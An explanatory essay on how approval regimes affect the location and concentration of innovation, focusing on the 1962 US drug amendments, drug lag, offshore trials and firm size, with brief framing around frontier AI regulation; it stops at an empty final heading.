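# How pre-release review and approval regimes affect where and by whom advanced technology is developed

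## What approval regimes are and how they can change development

An approval regime forbids a product or activity until a public body permits it. Medicines are the best-known case. In most rich countries, a company may sell a new drug only after a government agency has reviewed the trial results and approved it. Similar rules cover medical devices, food additives, dams and the practice of many professions. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regimes for frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time.

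Governments adopt these rules to protect the public from dangerous products. Economists have long argued over whether the rules also move development to countries with lighter regulation and concentrate it in fewer, larger firms. Review does not inevitably have either effect. Much depends on which act the rule forbids, how long the review takes, and how much an approval is worth to the firm that gets it.

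### Approval, lighter forms of review, and liability

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, define approval regulation by two powers. The regulator can require a firm to run experiments on its product before selling it, and it can keep the product off the market or remove it later. Many rules give the regulator only the second power. A cap on a city's taxis, for example, limits how many may operate but doesn't require any evidence about the drivers. Licensing is permission that a public body can grant, refuse or withdraw for a developer, an activity or a product. It meets the full definition of approval regulation when the applicant has to pass a test first, as doctors do.

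Lighter arrangements include notification and voluntary review. Under notification, a firm tells the government what it is about to sell and then sells it. Britain regulated medicines roughly this way before 1963. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, companies registered each new substance with the Ministry of Health, and the main safety check came once the drug was on sale. Under voluntary review, a firm can choose whether to submit its plans, as was the case for British drug trials until 1971. Pre-release review is a broader term for any government examination of a product before its release, whether or not the examiner can block it.

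Even a full veto can be mild if it comes with a review clock, a deadline by which the reviewer must decide or the product may proceed. Until 1962, American law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sixty days to reject a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

The main alternative to review is liability, under which a firm can release a product without permission but a court makes it pay if the product does harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors that determine which system is preferable: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

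The ability to pay for harm matters most for firm size. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a start-up has $10 million and a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000 and it has no financial reason to spend $1 million on making the product safe. A company with $5 billion does have a reason, because it could have to pay for all the damage. Liability alone is therefore easier on small firms, and when a government introduces review, part of the new burden on them is a cost that other people previously bore.

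Liability can also deter firms that have done nothing wrong. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, use the example of nuclear plants, some with safe designs and some that need extra precautions. After an accident, a court may mistake a safe design for an unsafe one, and a builder who expects this may not build even a safe plant. A regulator who classifies the designs beforehand can remove that risk, so review can lead to the building of safe plants that liability alone would have deterred. The argument assumes that courts make errors and that the plant is worth more to society than to its owner. Both assumptions seem reasonable for nuclear power and many drugs, but less obviously so for other technologies.

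Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, recommends both liability and safety regulation. He reasons that regulators lack information and that injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay, so each system covers some of the other's failures. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, points out that Europe relies more on rules set in advance and the United States more on lawsuits. The absence of an approval requirement therefore means something different in each place.

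### The trigger

The act that triggers a rule, whether research, testing, production, sale or export, determines whether a firm can escape the rule by moving. A firm can escape a rule on laboratory work or manufacture by doing that work in another country, but it can't escape a rule on sale this way, because its customers stay where they are. A drug company that moves every chemist from New Jersey to Basel still needs the FDA's permission to sell in Ohio.

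Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, bases a theory of European power on the difference between capital, which can leave when rules become burdensome, and consumers, who mostly cannot. A government that regulates its consumer market therefore makes foreign firms choose between complying and losing those customers. Where making two versions of a product costs more than making one, firms often follow the strict rule worldwide, which Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The effect requires a large market and a capable regulator. If a small country has a demanding agency, firms can skip it, and people there go without the product.

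A firm that could escape a rule by moving may still stay, because moving costs money and its engineers may not want to go. Bradford notes that some businesses have moved to "pollution havens", countries with lax environmental rules, but not on the large scale that was feared.

Export rules create the opposite problem from sale rules, because they apply to goods that leave the country. A company whose customers are mostly foreign can avoid an export rule by producing abroad, unless the rule also covers the company's technology there.

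### Where, and by whom

"Where" can mean at least four things: the country of research, first testing, production, or first launch, when the product first goes on the market. An offshore shift is a move of any of these to another country, and one can move without the others. Grabowski and colleagues credited a drug to the country of the laboratory that produced it, whoever owned the laboratory. They would therefore count a discovery in a Swiss company's New Jersey laboratory as American, while a count by headquarters would make it Swiss. After 1962, a growing share of drugs from American laboratories went on sale first in Britain. This was a shift in first launch, and it isn't evidence that research jobs left the United States.

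Researchers also measure who develops technology in several ways. They count new firms, firms that innovate, and acquisitions, and they measure concentration, which is the share of innovation or sales held by the few largest firms. Suppose a start-up discovers something, cannot afford the review, and sells itself to a large company that can. The number of firms making discoveries that year is unchanged, but the large company's share of launches and the number of acquisitions have both risen. Competent researchers studying the same events could therefore find no concentration or a great deal of it, depending on which measure they use.

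### A worked example

A rule that treats every firm alike can still sort firms by size, and a small calculation shows how. A product will be worth 100 at launch and costs 40 to develop. Without review, any firm that makes it earns 60. Now add a review that costs 20, takes two years and ends in approval 80 percent of the time. If the firm pays both costs at the start, the project is worth

0.8 × 100 / (1 + r)² − 40 − 20

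where r is the firm's cost of capital, the yearly return its investors demand. A large firm that raises money at 10 percent gets 66.1 − 60 = +6.1 and goes ahead. A small firm whose investors want 20 percent gets 55.6 − 60 = −4.4 and drops the project.

The review fee costs each firm 20, and so does the chance of refusal. A two-year wait costs the large firm 13.9 and the small one 24.4, so the delay alone accounts for the regime's unequal effect on them.

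| Case | Firm at 10% | Firm at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | +60.0 | +60.0 |
| Review takes two years | +6.1 | −4.4 |
| Review takes eighteen months | +9.3 | +0.9 |
| Product half the size, two-year review | −6.9 | −12.2 |

Shortening the review by six months is enough to make the small firm develop the product again. In the last row, a smaller product is worth 50 and costs 20 to develop, but the review still costs 20 because compliance is a fixed cost that does not grow with sales. The product would earn 30 without review, but with review even the patient firm does not develop it. Review can therefore also push development toward products with big markets, regardless of which firm makes them.

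If ten large firms and ten small ones each had their own version of the original project, they would launch twenty products without review, half of them from large firms. With the two-year review, only the large firms would go ahead, and about eight of their ten products would win approval. The large firms' share of products would rise from half to all, but each would earn 6.1 on average instead of 60, unless the lack of rivals let it charge more. A rise in concentration is therefore poor evidence that the large firms wanted the rule.

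The same numbers show what the trigger does. If the rule applies to production, the large firm gains 53.9 by moving to a country without one, and will go if the move costs less than that. If the rule applies to sale at home, moving the factory gains nothing. But suppose a quarter of the product's value comes from a foreign market that has no review. The small firm can launch there immediately and collect 25, then wait for permission at home. Its project is now worth +6.7 instead of −4.4. It has moved no laboratory and no factory, only its first launch. (This assumes that a refusal at home would not hurt sales abroad, which may be optimistic.)

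In *The Effect of Uncertainty in Regulatory Delay on the Rate of Innovation* (1979), Braeutigam proved more generally that a firm undertakes less research when the discount rate is higher, taking part in the proceedings costs more, or the delay is longer. His model also includes resistance from rivals, which the table leaves out. The length of a review may therefore depend on who stands to lose from the decision. In one of his cases, the Southern Railway designed a large aluminum grain car, the "Big John Hopper", and proposed freight rates averaging 60 percent below the existing ones, to start in August 1961. Barge operators objected. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railway rates, rejected the proposal in 1963, two courts took up the matter, and the commission approved it in August 1965.

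### When nobody knows how long it will take

Firms complain about unpredictable regulators at least as much as slow ones. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, Stewart (2010) separates two complaints, that firms can't tell whether a product will pass and that they can't tell how long the decision will take. For a firm that cares only about average returns, the 80 percent figure in the calculation above already accounts for the first.

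An uncertain delay can be worth more to a firm than a certain delay of the same average length. At a 20 percent cost of capital, money that arrives in exactly two years is worth 0.694 of its face value today. With an even chance of no delay or a four-year delay, it is worth the average of 1 and 0.482, which is 0.741, so the firm should prefer the gamble. Each extra year of waiting reduces the present value by less than the year before, so the two years saved in the good case outweigh the two years lost in the bad one. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. In Braeutigam's example, an innovation pays $1 million a year from approval onward, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The innovation is worth $8.22 million if the delay is equally likely to be one, two or three years, and $8.18 million if the delay is certain to be two years.

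The effect can occur even when firms don't underestimate the delay, which is the cause Stewart gives. In Braeutigam's example, the firm knows the odds exactly. In the running example, the gamble would raise the small firm's project from −4.4 to −0.7.

The complaints are still reasonable, because uncertainty harms firms in other ways. A small firm with enough cash to last three years can survive a review that is certain to take two. Under the gamble, it gets its answer at once half the time and runs out of money the other half, so the discount factor falls from 0.741 to 0.5 and the project is worth −20. In practice, such a firm would probably sell itself to a richer one before running out of cash, which would appear in the statistics as an acquisition. Braeutigam also allows for two other exceptions: a firm that has hired staff and booked a factory for a launch date loses money if the date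 slips, and a firm that dislikes risk enough will choose the certain delay.

Uncertainty about future rules may also delay investment. Viscusi (1983) showed that this uncertainty worsens the loss of productivity when firms cannot undo their investments. Stewart likewise expects firms to suspend investment when they cannot predict what the law will be and the best plan depends on it. Because the uncertainty is about the rules themselves, firms can start waiting before any law passes and before any reviewer has held up a product.

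Uncertainty about what the reviewer wants to see can also delay approval. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2014) found that a product's technological novelty had little to do with the length of its review in American medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007. Procedure mattered much more, and guidance on the content of applications was associated with a drop of about 40 percent in approval times for later entrants. An agency can write such guidance without lowering its standards, so some delay may have little to do with safety.

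### Approval as a certificate

Review can also benefit the firm, because a trusted agency can tell a good product from a bad one when buyers often cannot.

Carpenter and colleagues model this with one firm and one regulator. Neither knows the product's true quality, though the firm has the better estimate. The firm can run up to two experiments, then submit the product or withdraw it. Each experiment costs the firm money, and its success or failure is public. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm would settle for, and its standard is high enough that it approves no untested product. The firm therefore produces more evidence than it would have on its own, and weak products drop out. Buyers then face a narrower range of quality and so buy more, even if they are indifferent to risk itself.

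The model leaves out many of the costs of approval, and because it includes only one firm, it cannot show who gains most. Presumably the unknown firm does, since buyers already trust an established company's name. In the running example, the small firm breaks even if approval raises the product's value from 100 to 108, but it needs 216 to do as well as it would without review. The 216 figure assumes that buyers would have paid an unknown company the full 100 for an untested product. If they would have paid only 40, the firm earns nothing without review, and an approval that raises the value above 108 brings in a firm that would not otherwise have entered the market. Stewart accepts that certification adds value but doubts that it fully covers the cost of compliance.

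A stronger claim is that approval makes room for good products by removing bad ones. Carpenter (2009), in *Approval Regulation*, gives the example of an American review in the 1960s and 1970s that took hundreds of older drugs off the market and was followed about ten years later by better psychiatric medicines. Carpenter described this research as still under way. The timing suggests a link, but much else happened in psychiatry in those years.

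Approval regimes can put unfamiliar firms at a disadvantage because the regulator knows less about them. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models an agency that must decide when to stop collecting information and approve a product. Approval is hard to reverse, so waiting has value, and it has more value the less the agency knows about the firm. Firms that submit many products get faster decisions, in some cases even when their safety record is below average. The first product for a given disease also gets a faster decision than later ones, and firms with more capital tend to arrive first. In this model, organized patients can put pressure on the agency, but companies have no political influence over it. Better outcomes for large firms therefore do not by themselves show regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, though capture may still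 be at work in a given case.

So certification helps the newcomer with buyers, and unfamiliarity hurts it with the agency. Theory does not settle which is larger.

### The missing comparison

These effects are hard to measure because the most important ones leave no record. The small firm in the example never applies, so the regulator's files show only the other product, which passed. A researcher has to work out what would have happened without the rule.

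The number of new drugs in America fell in the years around the 1962 drug law, but Grabowski and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell whether the law caused the fall. Perhaps only unimportant drugs had disappeared, or the easy discoveries had run out. Thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the law. Better toxicology might have led companies to do more testing anyway.

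One way to choose between the explanations is to project the earlier trend forward. The economist Sam Peltzman did this with figures for 1948 to 1962 and attributed the whole shortfall after that to the law. Another economist, Martin Baily, added a stand-in for exhausted research opportunities, based on the number of drugs introduced in earlier years. The stand-in worked well on data up to 1969, but its effect shrank to almost nothing when Grabowski and colleagues extended the series by five years.

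Their own solution was to compare the United States with Britain, which had good drug companies, the same science and its own thalidomide disaster, but lighter rules until 1971. They called this a "second-best" experiment, since the ideal one would need two copies of the United States. But British firms developed drugs with American buyers in mind, so the American law probably raised their costs too. If so, the comparison understates the law's effect.

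When projects move offshore, the comparison errs in the other direction and overstates the loss. Suppose two countries have 100 projects each, and a new rule drives ten from one to the other. The gap between them is now twenty, although the first country has lost only ten projects and the world has lost none. Grabowski and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing new drugs per unit of research spending rather than raw counts.

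Researchers can also compare products within one country. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to lighter regulation with types that it left alone. In the deregulated types, more firms entered, and innovation rose, most of all among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. This is a cleaner test than comparing two countries, since both groups share an economy and an agency. But the FDA did not pick the types at random. They were established kinds of device, so the same relief might work differently for a technology that nobody yet understands well. The design is also much better suited to studying who innovates than where.

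## The 1962 US drug law and the move of drug testing abroad

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which turned the FDA's brief safety check on new drugs into a full approval regime. Within about ten years, economists blamed the law for a decline in American drug innovation, and doctors comparing the United States with Britain found that Americans got many medicines later or not at all. Meanwhile, American companies had begun testing more of their new drugs on people abroad first.

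### What the law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver originally wanted to address drug prices and advertising. At hearings that began in 1959, critics told him that companies patented minor variants of old drugs and promoted them as breakthroughs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubted that Congress would have acted without the thalidomide disaster in Europe. By the time the bill passed, it had lost most of its provisions on price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

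The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe, which had been required since 1938. Before testing a new drug on people, they had to send the FDA their animal results and a plan for the human trials, and the agency could stop the trials at any point. Previously, companies could give experimental drugs to any qualified investigator as long as the drugs were labeled as experimental. The law also abolished the time limit on FDA review, so a drug stayed off the market if the agency had made no decision.

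The 1962 law extended review, which already applied to the sale of drugs, to testing in humans. A company could avoid the rule on testing by holding its first trials in another country.

Reviews also became slower. Grabowski and colleagues used estimates that the average FDA review took 7 months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues (1978), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation*, measured the time from the first filing for human trials to approval, which averaged 31 months for drugs approved in 1966 and 71 months for those approved in 1969. Some of that rise is an artifact, because the filing requirement only began in 1963 and so no drug approved in 1966 could have a measured time of more than four years.

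### Fewer new drugs

An average of 41.5 new drugs a year went on sale in the United States from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. These figures include only compounds never sold there before, so they leave out new brands and combinations.

To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman built a model of demand. It assumes that companies want a stock of drug formulas suited to the market they expect, and that each year they close part of the gap between their current stock and that target. He estimated the expected market from prescriptions and spending on doctors. With data for 1948 to 1962, the model tracked the number of new drugs well, including a drop from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than appeared.

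Peltzman's model did not account for changes in science, so it would have attributed a fall in new drugs to the 1962 law even if chemists had run out of good ideas in 1963. Peltzman did, however, use Britain as a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many in 1966 to 1971.

Losing those drugs would not matter much if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors eventually stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so sales of such drugs should fall. He concluded from sales patterns and expert ratings that no more than about 10 percent of new drugs had been ineffective before the law, and that the proportion had hardly changed since. The sales test depends on doctors noticing when a drug fails, which the industry's critics at Kefauver's hearings had doubted, so the expert ratings are probably the better evidence.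 He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases, but this leaves out any gain in safety.

The FDA disputed that the law was to blame for the decline in new drugs. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that important drugs were still arriving at a steady rate and that the decline was mostly among trivial ones. He also thought that research had reached a plateau. Many drug classes already included several similar drugs, and the remaining diseases were the ones scientists understood least. New drugs had become rarer in England, France and West Germany too.

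Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* compares four FDA lists of important drugs, drawn up between 1971 and 1974. The lists differ widely. For 1959, the 1971 list has 21 important drugs and the 1974 list has four. The average number of important drugs per year fell from 14.5 in 1955–62 to 9.1 in 1963–70 on the 1971 list, but only from 4.4 to 4.3 on the 1974 list. Schmidt's claim therefore depends on which list is used. Sales figures don't support it, because drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from about 20 percent of American drug sales in 1961 to 5.5 percent in 1971.

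The plateau is a better argument, because the decline was international. But European governments had also tightened their rules after thalidomide. American companies accounted for 38 to 47 percent of British drug sales, so anything that reduced their output at home would also reduce the number of new drugs in Britain.

### The British comparison, step by step

Grabowski and colleagues tried to work out how much of the decline each explanation could account for. They divided the number of new drugs that each country's laboratories had discovered by the industry's research spending there about five years earlier. Turned upside down, their figures give the research cost of one new drug:

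| Period | United States (millions of 1963 dollars) | Britain (millions of 1963 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of developing a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If a shortage of new research opportunities, better toxicology and fear of another thalidomide affected both countries equally, they explain a threefold rise in the United States, and the 1962 law explains the remaining doubling.

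The regression is a more careful version of that division. British research productivity, meaning new drugs per unit of spending, fell by about 15 percent a year from 1960 to 1970. The economists stopped at 1970 because Britain's own stricter law took effect the next year. They assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate without the amendments, and estimated how much further it dropped from 1962 onward. On this estimate, the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3.

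They also replaced the simple before-and-after variable with the length of FDA reviews, which gave a factor of 1.86. Allowing for a growing lag between research and launch lowered the two estimates slightly, to 2.16 and 1.83. Regulation accounted for a little more than a third of the total rise in cost.

The 15 percent assumption favored the FDA. Estimating the rate from the American data gave about 9 percent a year, which would have attributed more of the decline to the law. Other choices worked against the FDA. The British baseline is only two years long, and the before-and-after variable counts all of 1962 as after the law, although Congress didn't pass it until October. The law's estimated effect therefore includes a poor year that it can hardly have caused. A doubling is still a reasonable estimate, but the true uncertainty is wider than 1.8 to 2.3.

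Britain's Medicines Act, which took effect in 1971, required proof of efficacy and made the review of trial plans compulsory. The cost of a new drug there then more than doubled, while the American cost rose by about a third, which also suggests that regulation raises costs. But Schmidt was right that there was an international cause too, and on these figures it raised American costs more than the 1962 law did.

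### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the medicines that British and American doctors could prescribe. The delay between a medicine's availability in one country and in another became known as the drug lag.

In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna found the widest gaps in drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system, along with diuretics and antibacterials. Propranolol, an early beta-blocker (a class of heart drug), reached Britain three years before the United States. The FDA at first approved it only for minor uses, and took another five years to allow it for angina. The asthma drug cromolyn arrived five and a half years late. Safer slow-release potassium tablets were missing from the American market for twelve years, while patients took an older kind that Wardell and Lasagna considered dangerous.

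According to Lasagna and colleagues, 82 new drugs appeared in Britain, the United States or both between 1972 and 1976. Only 29 percent reached both countries, and of those, 2.4 times as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first. Of the drugs available in only one country, 2.6 times as many were available in Britain as in the United States.

The lag was much longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues suggested that this was because it is easier to prove that an antibiotic works. If so, the efficacy requirement probably caused part of the lag, since a general shortage of ideas would not obviously have delayed heart drugs in only one country. The lag also shrank after 1971, when Britain tightened its rules and the FDA made some of its own more flexible. By 1974 the British lead in antibacterials had disappeared.

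### What the law protected people from

Supporters of strict review often cite thalidomide, which the FDA kept off the US market under the 1938 law. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* credits the FDA's refusal with preventing the birth defects seen elsewhere. But the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the agency was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light. It also quotes two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide either.

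The case for the controls on trials is stronger. Thalidomide's American distributor had given it to doctors to try on patients with very little oversight, and the 1962 law directly addressed that practice. Wardell and Lasagna, severe critics of the FDA, accepted that the new system had largely stopped companies from giving people drugs after skimpy animal tests. They also thought the efficacy requirement was desirable in principle. The law also meant that a doubtful drug could no longer reach the market just because the FDA had not found grounds to reject it in time.

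Wardell and Lasagna also looked for harm that Americans had escaped because of the lag. They found two drugs that had been available only in Britain before they were withdrawn or restricted there for safety reasons, and a disinfectant that caused skin ulcers when used on diapers. Britain had also had an epidemic of asthma deaths in the 1960s, but the suspected inhaler contained an old drug. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from the lag.

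That conclusion may have been premature. Practolol, a beta-blocker that Britain had allowed and the United States had not, turned out to cause serious eye damage, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. The comparison also covered only ten years. If strict review prevents a disaster like thalidomide once every thirty years, a ten-year comparison will probably show only the delays it causes.

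### First trials and first launches abroad

Lasagna and colleagues asked 36 American-owned companies about every new compound they had given to people since 1963. The companies had tested 859. From 1963 to 1969, they gave an average of 8 percent to people abroad first. The share reached 34 percent in 1973 and 31 percent in 1974. It was 47 percent in the incomplete figures for 1975, when the survey ended.

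In 1973, the four largest companies were already testing half of their new drugs abroad first. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* cites an earlier survey of fifteen large companies that put the 1974 share at about half, well above the 31 percent for all 36 companies. Large companies were more likely to have foreign subsidiaries that could run trials, which probably explains the difference.

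Companies had reason to test drugs abroad even though the FDA's long-standing reluctance to accept foreign trials meant repeating the work in the United States. Only about one in eight drugs that entered human trials reached the market, and companies suspended work on half within about fifteen months. A company with eight candidates could try them all abroad, drop the failures, and repeat the trials in the United States for the one or two that looked promising. Repeating those trials was a small burden compared with the American paperwork the company avoided on the rest. In 1975 the FDA issued rules that made foreign results easier to use, which removed one reason for keeping trials at home.

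Research spending moved abroad less than first trials did. American drug companies spent 5.0 percent of their research budgets abroad in 1961, 8.3 percent in 1971 and 15.4 percent in 1974, according to Grabowski. Part of the increase after 1971 may reflect the dollar's fall against European currencies. Their research spending in the United States more than doubled after inflation between 1961 and 1974, though it grew by less than 2 percent a year after 1971.

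First launch changed most of all. Grabowski and Vernon traced the drugs that American laboratories had discovered and that went on sale in Britain:

| British launch | Drugs | On sale in US first | Same year | Later in US, or not yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 57 | 38 | 13 | 6 |
| 1963–65 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 1966–68 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 1969–71 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

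The share of new drugs that reached Britain before the United States rose from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds. Until 1971, most of that rise came from a sharp fall in the number launched first in the United States. The number launched first in Britain stayed between eight and twelve in each three-year period after 1962, until it jumped to eighteen in 1972–74. For most of the 1960s, then, the table mainly shows a decline in American launches, with a smaller move of launches to Britain.

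### The ban on exporting unapproved drugs

A company that launched a drug in Britain first usually couldn't make it in the United States, because American law prohibited the export of new drugs that the FDA had not approved, except to experts for research. When FDA reviews took seven months, companies lost little from this ban. Once reviews took two years or more, a company with a foreign factory could sell the drug abroad while it waited, but a company without one had to license the drug to someone else or forgo those sales.

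This meant that drug companies had to begin production abroad. Economists expected American companies to make a new product at home, export it, and build foreign plants later, when local rivals threatened those sales. The safety benefit was also doubtful wherever the importing country had a competent agency of its own, since that agency could decide whether to admit the drug.

It is unclear how many factories moved abroad because of the ban. Grabowski notes that companies had started replacing exports with foreign production before 1962, and lists tariffs, taxes and licensing rules among the reasons. Each of the eight most innovative companies of 1967–71 had plants in at least eight foreign countries. For companies like these, the ban may have affected which existing plant made a new drug more often than whether they built a new plant.

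A bill introduced in 1978 would have permitted some exports of unapproved drugs, but Congress did not relax the ban until the Drug Export Amendments Act of 1986. That law let companies ship an unapproved drug to 21 listed countries, mostly in Western Europe, if the importing country had approved the drug and the company was actively seeking approval in the United States. Companies could now supply those markets from American factories during an FDA review, but they had already had more than twenty years to build capacity elsewhere.

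### How much of the move regulation explains

Regulation best explains the shift toward launching new American drugs abroad first. Between 1972 and 1973, the foreign sales of fifteen major American drug companies rose 30 percent, while their domestic sales rose 10 percent. Faster growth gave companies a good reason to sell more abroad, but it does not explain well why they would launch in Britain, a market one-seventh the size of the American one, before launching at home. Grabowski considered this practice unique to the drug industry among American multinationals, and the obvious difference from other industries was that drug approval rules varied by country.

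The move of first human trials abroad fits the timing of the law less closely. The rule on trials took effect in 1963, but the large move came after 1969, and it continued after Britain made the review of trial plans compulsory in 1971. A slow response is plausible, since companies had to find foreign doctors and build up staff, and the FDA issued stricter standards for trials in 1970. Britain's controls also remained lighter than America's. A British report on the industry, quoted by Wardell and Lasagna, listed the drug registration system among Britain's attractions, provided it stayed "reasonable and non-bureaucratic".

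Regulation was probably the largest cause of the shift in testing, though Lasagna and colleagues said they could not measure its exact influence. Taxes can hardly explain where a few volunteers take the first dose of a drug. Good foreign hospitals and scientists made the move possible, but they already existed in the early 1960s, when American companies rarely used them for first trials.

Unlike the move of drug testing abroad, the decline in America's share of drug discovery began well before the 1962 amendments. American laboratories originated 76 percent of the new drugs approved in the United States around 1954 and only 47 percent around 1973. Industry laboratories outside the United States did the original work on beta-blockers, cromolyn and a new class of ulcer drug. Between 1969 and 1972, drug research spending grew by 14 to 25 percent a year in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden,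 France and Japan, compared with 4 to 8 percent in the United States. Foreign science was catching up anyway, and the 1962 law may have accelerated this by making American research less productive.

Taxes and market growth matter more for factories and research budgets than for trials. A company with rising sales in Germany has reason to build a plant and a laboratory there regardless of what the FDA does. None of these studies separated the effects of taxes and market growth from those of the export ban or the cost of American trials, so it remains unknown how much regulation contributed to the move in production and research spending.

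## How drug approval changed which firms innovate

The 1962 law applied the same rules to every drug company. Within ten years, far fewer companies were introducing new drugs, and the largest companies' share of new-drug sales had about doubled. Small companies have since regained a role, first by discovering drugs and later by also applying to the FDA themselves, although large companies still end up with many of their drugs.

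### Fewer innovators after 1962

Grabowski and Vernon compared the five years before the law with the ten years after it. They measured innovation by each new drug's sales in its first three full years on the market, so widely used drugs counted for more.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies with at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Sales of new drugs (millions of dollars) | 1,220 | 739 | 727 |
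| Four most innovative companies' share of those sales | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Four largest companies' share of those sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The fall from 51 companies to 23 is weaker evidence than it looks, because when two-thirds of new drugs disappear, many companies that had one or two will have none, even if the law treats all companies alike. The eight most innovative companies made 71 percent of new-drug sales in 1957–61. Suppose they also had 71 percent of the drugs, and the other 43 companies had one or two each. Removing drugs at random until 76 remained would then leave about 27 companies with a new drug, close to the actual 23.

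The share of innovation held by the four most innovative companies has a similar problem, because those companies are chosen after the results are known, and luck matters more when there are fewer drugs. The figures for the four largest companies are more convincing, since Grabowski and Vernon ranked those companies by total drug sales. Their share of the whole market hardly changed, but their share of innovation doubled. Their sales of new drugs rose from about $293 million to $354 million, while other companies' fell from $927 million to $373 million.

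Nearly all of that change came after 1966. The delay is plausible, since many drugs launched in the first years after the law were already well into development when it passed. But a few bestselling drugs could also change a share like this substantially in five years.

Grabowski and Vernon also compared innovation with firm size across 51 firms. In the first two periods, a firm's innovation was roughly proportional to its sales. In the third, innovation increased more than proportionally with sales among the largest firms. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued decades earlier that large firms would dominate innovation, but most studies, including those of the drug industry, had found little support for his argument.

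### Thomas's comparison by firm size

These figures have no comparison group, so something other than regulation might have favored large companies in the late 1960s. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) addressed this by using British research productivity as the control, as in the earlier study with Grabowski and Vernon, but it examined how the effect of FDA regulation differed among American companies of different sizes, with size measured by research spending.

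Thomas found that regulation caused "devastating" losses of research productivity at smaller companies. The largest companies had only moderate losses and apparently benefited overall, because their sales gains from weaker competition outweighed those losses.

A company can gain from a rule that makes its own research less productive if the rule also protects the products it already sells. The large firm in the running example earns 53.9 less on its project once review exists. To recover that from the new product alone, the product would have to be worth about 182 instead of 100. But suppose the firm already sells ten older drugs, each worth 100, and review keeps out rivals that would have taken customers from them. The value of those drugs then has to rise by only 5.4 percent to make up the loss. A start-up has no older drugs, so it can't offset a loss this way.

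The FDA's defense of the law makes this more believable. Its commissioner had said that the missing drugs were mostly trivial ones, and if so, they were the ones that would have competed most directly with a large company's established products.

A 1987 study by the economist Jensen offers some contrary evidence. According to Toole's *The Role and Contribution of Federally Funded Basic Research in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (1998), Jensen found that stricter regulation reduced the number of new drugs a company could expect to produce, but that company size had no significant effect on what an extra dollar of research yielded. Jensen and Thomas could both be right if small companies were originally more productive per dollar and regulation removed their lead. Still, a devastating loss at small firms is hard to reconcile with no visible difference by size, so the general direction of Thomas's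 finding is safer to rely on than its strong wording.

### Why the same rule favored large companies

Drug approval changed which firms innovate partly because complying has a fixed cost, which is hardest on companies with small sales. Grabowski and Vernon cite an estimate that by the early 1970s a new drug took more than $10 million and eight to ten years to develop.

Large companies could also raise money more cheaply, partly because they could spread their risks. If each drug candidate has a 10 percent chance of success, a company with twenty unrelated candidates has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Investors in a company with only one candidate will want a much higher return, so delay costs that company more.

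Foreign subsidiaries also helped. A small company without them could license its drug to a foreign firm, but Grabowski and Vernon thought the costs of informing a partner and negotiating a deal would use up part of the gain.

Regulatory capture is the more suspicious explanation. The economist George Stigler argued that a regulation's real purpose should be deduced from its effects. By that reasoning, if the largest drug companies gained from strict approval, they had probably arranged it. Carpenter rejects this inference because an agency that no company influences can produce the same pattern.

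Companies can also come to like a rule they never asked for. Viscusi, quoted by Carpenter, remarked that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the federal limit on workplace cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. They presumably stopped because the same expense now kept newcomers out. If Thomas is right, large drug companies had a similar reason to defend the 1962 law, whatever they first thought of it.

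### How a neutral regulator comes to favor familiar firms

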